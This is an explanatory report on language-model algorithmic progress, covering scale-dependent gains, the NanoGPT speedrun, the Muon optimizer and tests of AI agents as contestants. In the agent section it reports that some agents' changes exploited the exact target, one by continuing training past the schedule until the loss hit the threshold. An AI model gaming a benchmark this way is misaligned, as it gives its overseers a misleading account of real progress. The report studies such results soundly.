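A group may have enough computing power to run an experiment and still miss the advance, because the gain is too small at the scale the group can test. The main evidence comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters and changed one component at a time, trying several learning rates (the size of the optimizer's steps) for each version. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a validation loss of 5.3, the lowest value that all of them reached.

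| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling before each step inside the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of the original position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of the earlier GELU function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

None of these comes near the threshold of 3 for a major advance, and their combined gain is even smaller than the table suggests. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer that lacks four of the newer components. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but they measured only 1.33. In the comparison with the LSTM, they measured 7.9 instead of the predicted 21.7. They suggest that a model's components work best together, so removing one does more damage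 than replacing the whole set. The measurements are rough. When they used individual training runs instead of fitted curves, 1.33 became 2.7 and 7.9 became 5.9.

They next trained the modern transformer, the retro transformer and the LSTM at a range of sizes. At a loss of 5.3 the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, and at 4.4 it was 29 times as efficient. The second figure is probably an extrapolation, because the largest LSTM they trained used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and by their fitted curve an LSTM would need several times that to reach 4.4.

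The two transformers, by contrast, improved at almost the same rate, with exponents of 0.093 for the modern version and 0.089 for the retro one. Gundlach and colleagues treat the components that differ between them as scale-invariant. But if the exponents are taken literally, the gain from those components would grow about 1.8-fold between 10¹⁶ and 10²² FLOP, which is a lot for a gain that started at 1.33.

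To see how much of the field's progress these results could explain, they extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. The reconstructed gain over an LSTM is

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

Replacing the LSTM with a transformer accounts for a 352-fold gain in the reconstruction, and Chinchilla's better division of compute between model size and data accounts for another 3.7-fold. Everything else included comes to 2.6-fold, most of which is a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts taken from other papers. Because the gains multiply, shares are measured in logarithms, so the two scale-dependent changes account for ln(352 × 3.7)/ln(3,360), or 88%, of the reconstructed progress. Someone training models with 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold from all the new algorithms combined, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give over ten years.

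The total is very uncertain. The models were very small and read only 128 tokens at a time, and the curves extend to about 65,000 times the compute of the largest training run. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI called an earlier version of this extrapolation heroic. If the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves held to their measured values at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930 for the same period, about twice the revised figure. Far fewer people have worked on scaling LSTMs than on scaling transformers, so better tuning might narrow the gap between them.

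The 88% share is more robust than the total, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the two changes accounted for most of the progress under every assumption they tried. The share might even be too low. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, cites two papers in which the gain from mixture-of-experts also grows with compute. The estimated gain is 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one paper and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. These estimates differ widely, but both are well above 2.

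### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) made much the same distinction between scale-invariant and scale-dependent gains, but called them compute-independent and compute-dependent advances. Henry Josephson, a co-author, described what this might mean for discovery in a guest article for Epoch AI.

The group tested several methods on small versions of GPT-2, with up to about 165 million parameters. LayerNorm, rotary embedding and FlashAttention, which they class as compute-independent, gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times. The compute-dependent methods helped little or made the models worse. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) puts the gains from compute-dependent advances at 10 to 50 times or more, and guesses that they make up perhaps 99% of all progress. He concludes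 that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate, which gives organisations with large clusters a significant advantage.

The classification is weaker evidence than it sounds because it rests partly on which methods appeared only in large models, and a method can be missing from small models because they don't need it. Multi-query attention, one of Josephson's main examples, reduces the memory that attention uses. In his table, he estimates its training gain at 1, meaning none. It is valuable because it eases a memory problem that grows with the model. A small group couldn't demonstrate the full benefit, but it could calculate in advance that larger models would run short of memory and design a fix.

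The Transformer supports Josephson's conclusion less well. Sanderson and colleagues class it as compute-dependent and take their estimate of a 20- to 50-fold gain from the original paper. On English-to-French translation, the smaller Transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the best competing design used 7.7 × 10¹⁹. The larger Transformer used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and roughly matched a combination of several older models that had used 1.2 × 10²¹. The evidence for one of the largest gains on record came from a single eight-GPU machine. Sanderson and colleagues also say that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent advances in small experiments.

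### When a small experiment is enough

Whether a small group could find a gain that grows with scale depends on how large the gain already is at the computing budgets available to the group. If the gain is too small to notice at those budgets, it depends on whether the trend across them suggests that the gain will grow with more computing power.

Detecting the Transformer's advantage took little computing power. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 7.9 at a loss of 5.3, which the LSTM reached with only about 10¹⁶ FLOP, or two minutes at full speed on the machine that the Transformer's authors used. Seeing the gain grow also took little computing power. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, a GPU from 2017, although they knew which architecture to test and nobody in 2016 did. The field of application also matters. Sanderson and colleagues cite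 a study of speech models in which LSTMs were more efficient than transformers at small scales, so a group that tried the idea only on speech at those scales might have given up on it.

Chinchilla is the opposite case. A developer with a fixed budget C = 6ND has to choose between a larger model (N) and more text (D). In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that put most of any extra compute into the model, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that the two should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues took Chinchilla's fitted loss as correct and calculated the loss that a model would reach under Kaplan's rule. They then worked out how much less compute would reach the same loss under Chinchilla's. The ratio between the two budgets is the gain:

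M(C) = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ · C · (28,737.9/C^0.2482 + 20.337/C^0.0756)^6.512

Putting a few budgets into the formula gives:

| Compute under Kaplan's rule (FLOP) | Gain from switching to Chinchilla's |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1.5 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 |
| 10²³ | 7 |
| 10²⁵ | 46 |

A group working at 10¹⁹ FLOP would have found no difference between the two rules. If it had tested budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, it would have seen the gain shrink as the budget grew, and might reasonably have concluded that Kaplan's rule was best for large models. The difference becomes hard to miss only above about 10²¹ FLOP. DeepMind used about 10²³ FLOP, 2,600 times the compute used for the Transformer paper.

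Still, the correction may not have needed so much compute. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to three causes: the models were small, the parameter counts left out the part of the model that represents tokens, and every run had the same warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises. Someone could have caught the second and third with careful work on small models. But the papers that Gundlach and colleagues cite for this explanation date from 2024, two years after DeepMind's large runs revealed the error.

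These two cases suggest that small groups have a fair chance of finding a new architecture that is better from the start and improves faster, but are unlikely to find a correction that matters only in large runs unless theory or a careful check of earlier work leads them to it. Two cases can't show which kind of advance is more common. The record is also biased towards the first kind, because it leaves out the unknown number of good ideas that small groups dropped after a disappointing test.

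Forethought argues that more compute also makes a scale-dependent advance easier to notice, because even a crude version will beat a carefully tuned older method. A poor implementation of the Transformer in 2026 might be only 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but nobody would overlook it. If so, a large laboratory can find the idea later with less skill than a small group needs to recognise it while the gain is still modest. Conversely, many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and whom Ho cites in the Epoch AI essay.

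The researcher Tom Davidson disputes that discovery needs the largest runs. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and notes that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer runs worldwide are now near the largest scale. Josephson considers this a fair point but replies that the meaning of "small" has changed. A leading laboratory's small experiment may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many gains that depend on scale but more than most independent researchers can access. Both could be right. Davidson's argument shows that discovery can happen well below the largest scale, but the scale Josephson describes is close to the 1,000 H100s that Barnett projects for 2028. Neither Davidson nor Josephson establishes how many advances could still be detected with eight H100s.

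### How much there was to find

Small groups have found few major advances, but large laboratories may not have found many either. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes argues that better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have improved training efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018. He allows a factor of 2 or 3 for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 for the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and about 2 for newer methods that they didn't test. If a major advance is a threefold gain in efficiency, a tenfold gain is equivalent to about two major advances from the entire field in eight years. If Byrnes is right, the scarcity of major advances from small groups is weak evidence about their ability.

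He also offers two explanations for why the Chinchilla correction took until 2022. The first is that the mistake made little difference until training runs became very large, and researchers then found it fairly soon. The second is that finding it required training many large models. The gains in the table above fit the first explanation, and Barnett's estimate of 10²³ FLOP fits the second.

Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models, and he raised his estimate from 3–5 to 10 after other people commented. One commenter listed about 15 methods from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. Someone from the paper's side replied that these fall outside the period they studied, which ends in 2023. Dario Amodei's account is harder to reconcile with Byrnes's. He has written that every leading company regularly finds gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes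 2 times, and occasionally about 10 times. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some hardware improvements twice, but outsiders can't check. If Amodei is right, large laboratories are finding major advances that are not in the public record.

Byrnes treats fitting the training calculation to particular chips as a separate category of work. The total gain from it is limited, even over many years, because no program can use more than 100% of a chip, but new hardware keeps creating new problems to solve. This work should suit small groups better than most pre-training research. FlashAttention is an example, and to test it a group needs a few of the newest chips and a way to check that the faster program gives the same answer.

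## Contests with fixed hardware and a fixed target

Eight H100s are also the standard hardware for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed validation loss in the least time. Anyone can enter, and each new record builds on the published code of earlier ones. The contest shows what people can still discover with one machine, though only for a very small model.

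### The rules, and how to tell a gain from luck

*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues, 2024) started from a program by Andrej Karpathy that reproduced the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in 45 minutes on eight H100s. It set a target loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. Contestants can change almost everything, including the architecture and the optimizer, but not the text or how it is split into tokens. In January 2025 one contestant beat the existing record with a run of 2.77 minutes, but the organisers listed it separately because it used a more efficient token vocabulary, which broke the rule against changing how the text is split.

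Only training is timed, not preparation such as compiling the program. In early 2025, compiling took about five minutes, longer than the training itself. After the 21st record, the organisers banned a compiler setting that cut about 3 seconds from the timed run but added about 25 minutes of preparation.

Two runs of the same program end with slightly different losses, because they start from different random numbers. Contestants therefore have to repeat a run until the results show, at the 1% level of significance, that the mean loss is no higher than 3.28. For n runs with mean loss m and standard deviation s, the usual test statistic is

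t = (3.28 − m) / (s/√n)

The larger t is, the less likely it is that a program whose true mean lies above 3.28 would do so well by luck.

Prime Intellect, a company that develops AI models, used a stricter check that can help estimate the noise. In the experiments for its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026), a result counted only if the mean of eight runs was below 3.27859, which is 0.00141 below the target. A program could pass by luck about once in a thousand attempts. For a normal distribution, that corresponds to 3.09 standard errors, so s, the standard deviation of a single run, is 0.00141 × √8 / 3.09, or about 0.0013. A single run that ends 0.001 below the target is therefore weak evidence, while an eight-run mean 0.001 below it is about two standard errors from the target.

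Even with repeated runs, a useless change can pass by chance if someone tries enough ideas. If someone tests 100 useless changes, each with a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. The remedy is to run the winning change again and judge it only on the new runs.

### From 45 minutes to 1.23

The best time fell 15-fold in the first eight months of the contest and has fallen another 2.4-fold since. The early times in the table come from *Modded-NanoGPT*. The later ones come from Larry Dial's *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025), the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient*, and METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.

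| Date | Best time (minutes) | Main change in that record |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 | Karpathy's program |
| June 2024 | 31.4 | Tuned learning rate, rotary position embedding |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon optimizer |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 | Four changes, mostly to the architecture |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 | A new software library for attention, with much longer texts |
| January 2025 | 2.93 | Smaller batches of text per step |
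| About October 2025 | 2.33 | Many small changes |
| March 2026 | 1.43 | Many small changes |
| Reported August 2026 | 1.23 | Many small changes |

The overall speedup is 45/1.23, or about 37 times. The machine costs $24 an hour, so the timed part of a run now costs about 50 cents.

No single record comes near the threefold gain that would count as a major advance. The largest step, in October 2024, cut the time from 22.3 to 15.2 minutes, a factor of 1.47, and combined four changes. From mid-January 2025 to April 2026, no contribution gained more than 8%.

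Most of the speedup came from ideas that already existed. METR classified the 77 records up to March 2026 by the source of their main idea. Together, these records made training 31 times faster. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6. On a log scale, invented ideas account for about 14% of the total. The split is rough because an AI model helped with the labels and the line between adapting and inventing is partly subjective. Still, much of the 37-fold gain reflects how far Karpathy's simple program lagged behind known methods.

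Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but inventions made up a third of the later ones. Record 58, for example, introduced a form of attention with no clear precedent. Dial notes that many of the improvements from mid-2025 had appeared only in the contest's code, so someone who followed only research papers would have missed them.

### Who does the work and what it costs

METR (2026) estimated that people had put about 1,650 hours into the 82 records set up to April 2026, or about $250,000 of labour at $150 an hour. Ten of the 38 contestants accounted for 90% of the speedup.

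The estimate of hours is based on little evidence. METR interviewed two contestants, who recalled spending 5 to 40 hours on each of six records. It then used an AI model to estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussion, and raised all the estimates by 58% to match the interviews. The total excludes about 500 hours that one of the two contestants reported spending over a year on thinking about and discussing ideas.

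The two contestants had produced 25 records between them, and each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs. One contestant told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Contestants commonly worked on one H100 or an online notebook service and rented the full machine only for the final experiments.

Since January 2025, each 1% improvement has taken about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. Before then it cost about $200, because contestants were mostly copying techniques that others had paid to develop. An original change took roughly eight times as much effort per 1% as a copied one.

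### Muon

Muon, introduced in the third record, is the contest's best-known invention. Many researchers had tried to replace Adam, AdamW's predecessor, and Michael Crawshaw of the Flatiron Institute told the Simons Foundation that their papers form a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses". But the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, adopted Muon within a year.

The parameters in a transformer layer form matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Adam adjusts each number separately, while Muon treats each matrix as a whole, in three stages.

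The first stage builds up momentum. The gradient G is a matrix that gives, for each parameter, how the error would change if that parameter rose slightly. A gradient from one batch of text is noisy, so Muon keeps a running total in which older gradients fade:

M ← μM + G

Here μ is a number below 1 that sets how quickly they fade.

The next stage, called orthogonalization, evens out the momentum matrix M. Any matrix can be written as M = U S Vᵀ, where U and V hold perpendicular directions and S holds the singular values, which give the strength of M along each direction. If one singular value is 100 times another, a step along M goes almost entirely in the stronger direction. Muon is designed to replace M with UVᵀ, which keeps the directions but gives them all a strength of 1.

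Computing U and V exactly at every step would take too long. Muon approximates the result with matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very quickly. It divides M by its overall size, so that no singular value exceeds 1, calls the result X, and repeats this calculation five times:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. The multiplications leave the directions alone and change each singular value s to

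p(s) = as + bs³ + cs⁵

When s is small, the first term dominates and s more than triples, but the negative middle term limits its growth when s is near 1. The table shows the results of applying the polynomial to four starting values.

| Starting value | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.034 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
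| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.04 | 0.47 |

Directions that differed in strength by a factor of 1,000 now differ by a factor of 1.5. The values keep moving between about 0.7 and 1.1 instead of settling at exactly 1. Jordan and the other contestants found that the imprecision mattered little, so they chose coefficients that raise small values quickly rather than ones that reach 1 precisely.

The last stage updates the parameters:

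W ← W − ηO

W is the layer's parameter matrix, O is the result of the five rounds and η is the learning rate. Muon updates only the matrices in the hidden layers, and Adam still updates the input and output layers.

Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, set the Muon record with Jeremy Bernstein. Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had written a paper on Shampoo, an optimizer that Google researchers published in 2018. They had suggested the repeated multiplication as a way to do part of Shampoo's calculation with less computation, and Bernstein sent Jordan's group the draft. The group was already running a similar contest in image recognition, where it worked out much of the rest of the method by experiment, including the coefficients and the use of 16-bit numbers. By October 2024, a full test on the language model took 25 minutes on eight H100s, which cost about $10 to rent for that time. Muon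 was a small group's work in the strict sense, although it drew on a large laboratory's earlier method.

The record that introduced Muon cut the time by a factor of 1.26, and it is the only one of the first 21 records without a published log. Two later records refined Muon and split its extra work among the GPUs, which brought the combined factor to about 1.6. *Modded-NanoGPT* reports that Muon uses training text about 1.5 times as efficiently as Adam, for under 2% more time. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, claim a more cautious gain of at least 30%, for under 3% more time. These are the inventors' own figures, and they can't show how Muon compares with a carefully tuned AdamW in large models.

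### What Polar Express added

Jordan's group had found its coefficients by trial and error and used the same three in every round. Robert Gower, a researcher at the Flatiron Institute in New York, thought mathematicians could do better. He recruited David Persson, a specialist in matrix computation at Flatiron and New York University, and Noah Amsel, a doctoral student at the university. They asked which polynomial would bring the singular values closest to 1 in a given number of rounds.

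The best coefficients differ from round to round. At the start, the singular values may lie anywhere between nearly 0 and 1, so the polynomial has to raise the small ones steeply. Each round narrows the range, so later rounds can use a gentler, more accurate polynomial. The team's algorithm, Polar Express, calculates the best coefficients for every round. A contestant used it to set a new speedrun record in 2025, and the leading entries have used it since.

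The Simons Foundation, which runs the Flatiron Institute, credits the 1.23-minute time to Muon with Polar Express, but that time also depends on dozens of other changes. More exact orthogonalization doesn't always give a better model. In one of Prime Intellect's experiments, an AI model found coefficients that brought nearly all the singular values within 0.1% of 1, but the validation loss was 0.002 higher than with Jordan's coefficients. That difference is small enough to be noise, but it shows no sign of a benefit. A better approximation may need a new learning rate before it helps.

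### Which gains carry over to other sizes

A contest against the clock rewards any change that saves time, whether it reduces the number of operations or only runs them faster. Hans Gundlach, who led the reconstruction of progress from 2012 to 2023, has also estimated the number of operations behind each speedrun record. By his estimate, faster execution accounts for a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole contest, and fewer operations account for nearly all the rest. *Modded-NanoGPT* reports figures consistent with this. By early 2025 the time had fallen 15-fold and the text needed had fallen nearly 14-fold, from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion. Karpathy's program already included FlashAttention and other fast software, which left little to gain from better engineering.

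According to METR, Gundlach and Parker Whitfill both estimate that FLOP efficiency grows by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. That looks low for a contest that made training 37 times faster in little more than two years, because Gundlach spreads a gain of about 30 times over the seven years since GPT-2 was first trained in 2019 (1.61⁷ is 28). He treats the contest as quickly repeating what the field had learned since GPT-2.

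The contest's recent pace supports Gundlach's figure. From February 2025, when contestants had already used most known techniques, to August 2026, training became about 1.8 times faster per year. Both rates are below the 2.8 times a year that Ho and colleagues estimated for the whole field, but their estimate includes gains from better data, which the contest doesn't allow. A rough allowance for data raises Gundlach's rate to about 2.2.

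Gains in the contest's medium track, which starts from a model with 350 million parameters and has a target loss of 2.92, were similar but slightly smaller. Jordan also used the October 2024 version to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings for short texts, and cost $233 to train, compared with $576 using Karpathy's program. The same methods had made the small model about 3.5 times faster to train, so most of the benefit remained in a model twelve times larger, where the gain was 2.5 times.

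Some tricks are unlikely to work at much larger scales. Jordan expects this of logit softcapping, which limits how extreme the model's raw scores can become. Gundlach suspects that others, such as finely tuned learning rates, help only at the size where contestants tuned them.

The model in the 1.5-billion-parameter test is also still far smaller than a leading model. A speedrun in early 2025 used about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND rule, roughly 20 million times less than a leading model in 2024. Chinchilla's correction to Kaplan's rule made almost no difference at such budgets, so this kind of contest would not have revealed it.

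### Contests that fix something else

Every contest rewards whatever its rules leave free, so a record means different things in different contests.

| Contest | What stays fixed | What contestants try to reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Speedrun, main track | Text, target loss, eight H100s | Time |
| Speedrun, optimizer track | Text, target loss, model | Number of training steps |
| AlgoPerf | Several models and tasks, their targets, hardware | Time across all the tasks |
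| nanochat leaderboard | Target score on 22 tests, eight H100s | Time |
| NanoGPT Slowrun | Text, and in some tracks the time on eight H100s | Validation loss |

Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study was an early model for this kind of measurement, though it was not a contest. They fixed the target at the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that transformed image recognition in 2012, and looked for the least compute needed to reach it each year. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had fallen by a factor of about 1.7 a year. That is close to the speedrun's rate, but this may be a coincidence, because the rate in image recognition depends heavily on the chosen target.

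In the optimizer track of the speedrun, contestants can change only the optimizer, its settings and the model's starting values. This makes it easier to see what caused a gain, but the track measures only the number of steps, not how long each one takes. An optimizer that needs 10% fewer steps but 20% more time per step would set a record even though it trains more slowly.

AlgoPerf, a contest run by the industry consortium MLCommons, is designed to guard against methods that suit only one model. Each contestant submits a single training algorithm that has to work on a range of tasks, including image recognition, translation and speech, and the rules limit how much it can be tuned for each task. In the first round, with results published in 2024, a version of Shampoo entered by a team with members from Meta won the category that allowed tuning. A good AlgoPerf result is stronger evidence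 than a speedrun record that an optimizer works in general, but it takes far more computing to obtain.

Karpathy's nanochat leaderboard sets a target ability instead of a target loss. According to *Leaderboard*, the guide to the contest, a model has to beat the 1.6-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 from 2019 on a combined score over 22 tests. OpenAI trained that model on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, which would have cost about $43,000. The Simons Foundation puts the cost in 2026 at $48, about 900 times less. Cheaper hardware accounts for roughly a factor of ten. The rest comes from a combination of better methods and better training text, which contestants can choose.

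NanoGPT Slowrun reverses the speedrun's rules. Entrants get a small, fixed amount of text and generous compute, and the lowest validation loss wins. At first, the "limited" track allowed an hour on eight H100s, which is 100 times the compute of a standard single pass through the text, and another track had almost no limit. These rules favour methods that learn more from the same text but would be too slow for the speedrun.

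Slowrun's organisers have claimed a tenfold gain in data efficiency. The leaderboard's losses alone can't show whether this is true. Checking it requires training the standard method on ten times as much text and seeing whether it does no better. Even a real gain in data efficiency could come with a loss in compute efficiency. Suppose a method used 100 times the compute of a single pass to get the benefit of ten times the text. The standard method would reach the same loss with ten times the compute by training on the extra text, so the compute-equivalent gain would be 0.1.

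### AI agents as contestants

AI agents, language models that can write code and run experiments by themselves, have entered these contests too. By April 2026, four of the main track's records were credited to an agent and a person together. METR rated all four as fairly shallow, though not clearly different from typical human records of the same period. One of the agents found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting for months without anyone noticing.

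In May 2026 Prime Intellect let two commercial agents work on the optimizer track for two weeks, one using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the other Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 hours on H200s, a GPU slightly better than the H100. The best result was 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

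That is an improvement of 2% for hardware that would rent for more than $40,000, even at H100 prices. At METR's rate for the main track, the same improvement would have taken about $5,000 of human labour. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents because they also spent much of the time catching up with the human record, though they did so partly by reading it. Contra-Muon, a central part of the winning entry, came from a human contestant's public submission, and the agent using Claude found it only after staff restarted the agent. Staff intervened about 100 times. When they required every idea to pass a novelty test, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

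METR ran a better-controlled test on the main track, starting from the 85.6-second record of March 2026. It gave each of six models up to $10,000 and five days with 32 H100s, then reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in the reruns, which shows how easily noise can look like progress in a long search. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50% to 60% of those gains, because some changes exploited the exact target. One change continued training past the end of the schedule until the loss reached 3.28.

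METR summarises such results as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Agents do better on smaller budgets and people on larger ones. Assuming a 1% gain costs people $2,500, the horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. If the gain costs people $10,000, the horizons rise to $14,400 and $9,400.

Newer models have done much better. For its August comparison, Prime Intellect ran 18 models on the optimizer track for a total of 153 runs, with eight H200s each and no internet access. The agents started from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps. The best result claimed by a human, not yet confirmed, was 2,600 steps. The table gives some results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

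| Model | Best after 24 hours (steps) | Best overall (steps) | Days | Share of the gap to 2,600 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

The exact ranking deserves little weight. Two runs of the same model were about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, more than the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at that point. Fable 5 then ran for three times as long. Prime Intellect also started several runs for most models and continued only the most promising one, so the table shows good runs rather than typical ones. The baseline also depends on the test, since the same program counts as 3,250 steps under the contest's own rule.

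The difference between strong and weak models is much larger than this noise, and it had little to do with ideas, because nearly all the models found similar ones. The stronger models repeated borderline experiments, retried rejected ideas after other parts of the program had changed, and removed components that no longer helped. The weaker ones dropped whole families of methods after a single run or a bug in their own code. In most of the top runs, the model measured the noise itself instead of relying on the estimate in Prime Intellect's instructions, which was slightly too high.

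None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect could not tell whether this was a limit of the models or a result of the contest, which rewards small, quick improvements. Even without internet access, the agents' ideas were not necessarily original, because the models had learned about many published optimizers in training.

### What this means for a group with few people

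A small group no longer needs many programmers to test a large number of variations. Renting eight H200s for 8.7 days, the time Fable 5 used, would cost roughly $5,000 at H100 prices, plus the fee for the model. For that, a group could explore and combine known optimizer ideas with little human work. Someone with a new idea could use agents to tune it and look for mistakes, and the results suggest that the best models can do this carefully.

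Agents also shift the main cost of research from people's time to computing power. The two contestants METR interviewed spent little on GPUs, and most of the cost of their records was their own time. For METR's agents, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs, although METR thinks a more efficient set-up would lower this. If agents continue to need that much computing power, they will replace people with a resource that small groups lack even more. A large laboratory could run hundreds of agents at once, so they might widen its lead.

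The contests also give agents a single number to improve, a well-tuned baseline and a test that takes minutes. A group proposing a new architecture has to build all of this itself, and it may have to wait for much larger runs to learn whether the idea works. Success in a speedrun is therefore weak evidence that a few people with agents could find a major advance. Muon is still the best example of a widely useful method from the speedrun, and people invented it before agents took part.

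## Checking a claimed gain against tuned baselines and at larger scale

Muon's inventors reported a gain of 1.3 to 1.5 times. That figure could be too high if Adam would have done better with other settings, or if Muon's lead shrinks as models grow.

To check a claimed gain properly, a tester decides what to measure, tunes both methods with equal effort, compares them only at the end of training, and repeats the runs with different random seeds. The tester then does the same for several model sizes and amounts of text, and fits a curve to estimate how the gain changes with scale. Since early 2025, several groups have done at least part of this for Muon and AdamW. Their estimates of Muon's gain range from a factor of about 1.05 to 2.

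### Steps, operations or time

The gain measured from one pair of training runs depends on whether the tester counts steps, operations or time. Counting steps ignores how long each step takes. Counting operations by the 6ND rule ignores the optimizer's own arithmetic, and Muon does more of it than AdamW. Elapsed time includes both, but it also depends on the chips and on how well the code is written. The tester has to choose the measure before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick the most flattering one.

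In the blog post *AdamW or Muon?*, lucaslingle trained models with 4.7 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens and gave both optimizers the same amount of time. AdamW completed 50,000 steps and Muon 43,000, so each of Muon's steps took about 16% longer. Muon still finished with the lower loss, 2.237 against 2.243.

To convert that difference into compute, a tester can use a rule from Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. If the whole loss (not just the reducible part) falls as C^(−α), then for small changes

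ΔC/C ≈ (1/α) · (ΔL/L)

The exponent α can be as low as 0.05. At that value, the 0.27% difference between the two losses at 4.7 billion parameters implies that Muon's gain in time was a factor of about 1.05. Each Muon step took about 1.16 times as long as a baseline step, so the gain in steps was about 1.16 × 1.05, or 1.2. A faster implementation could bring the gain in time closer to 1.2 without any change to the method.

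At the largest scales, the extra time could cancel the gain. *Dion* (2025), which proposes an alternative to Muon, estimates the extra time for a training run like that of Llama 3's largest model, with 405 billion parameters and about a million steps. If the GPUs duplicated each other's work, as they did in the Muon programs of the time, orthogonalization would add 24 seconds to every step, or 278 days in total. Without duplication, the theoretical overhead is only 0.5%. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) later described a program that lets the GPUs divide this work by giving each one complete layers.

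### Tuning the baseline as hard as the new method

In the speedrun's optimizer track, tuning alone reduced the number of steps Muon needed by 100. *Leaderboard*, a page that copies results from the contest's logs, lists two Muon baselines from April 2026. One took 3,600 steps with a learning rate of 0.02 and a weight decay of 0.01. The other took 3,500 steps with both settings 25% higher.

Suppose someone had entered a version of Shampoo that reached the target in 3,550 steps. It would have beaten the first Muon baseline by 50 steps but lost to the second by 50, so changing two numbers in Muon would have erased the apparent advance. The page also lists AdamW at 5,625 steps, which makes the better-tuned Muon 1.6 times as efficient by this measure. But the page gives only one group of settings for AdamW, so a longer search might narrow that gap.

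Much larger errors have appeared in research papers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten optimizers whose inventors claimed gains over AdamW. The claimed gain was a factor of 2 for eight of the optimizers, 3 for another and 1.4 for SOAP. Several of these teams had taken their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe, AdamW became up to twice as efficient on a model with about 100 million parameters. SOAP's inventors were among the few who had tuned AdamW separately, and their claim came closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

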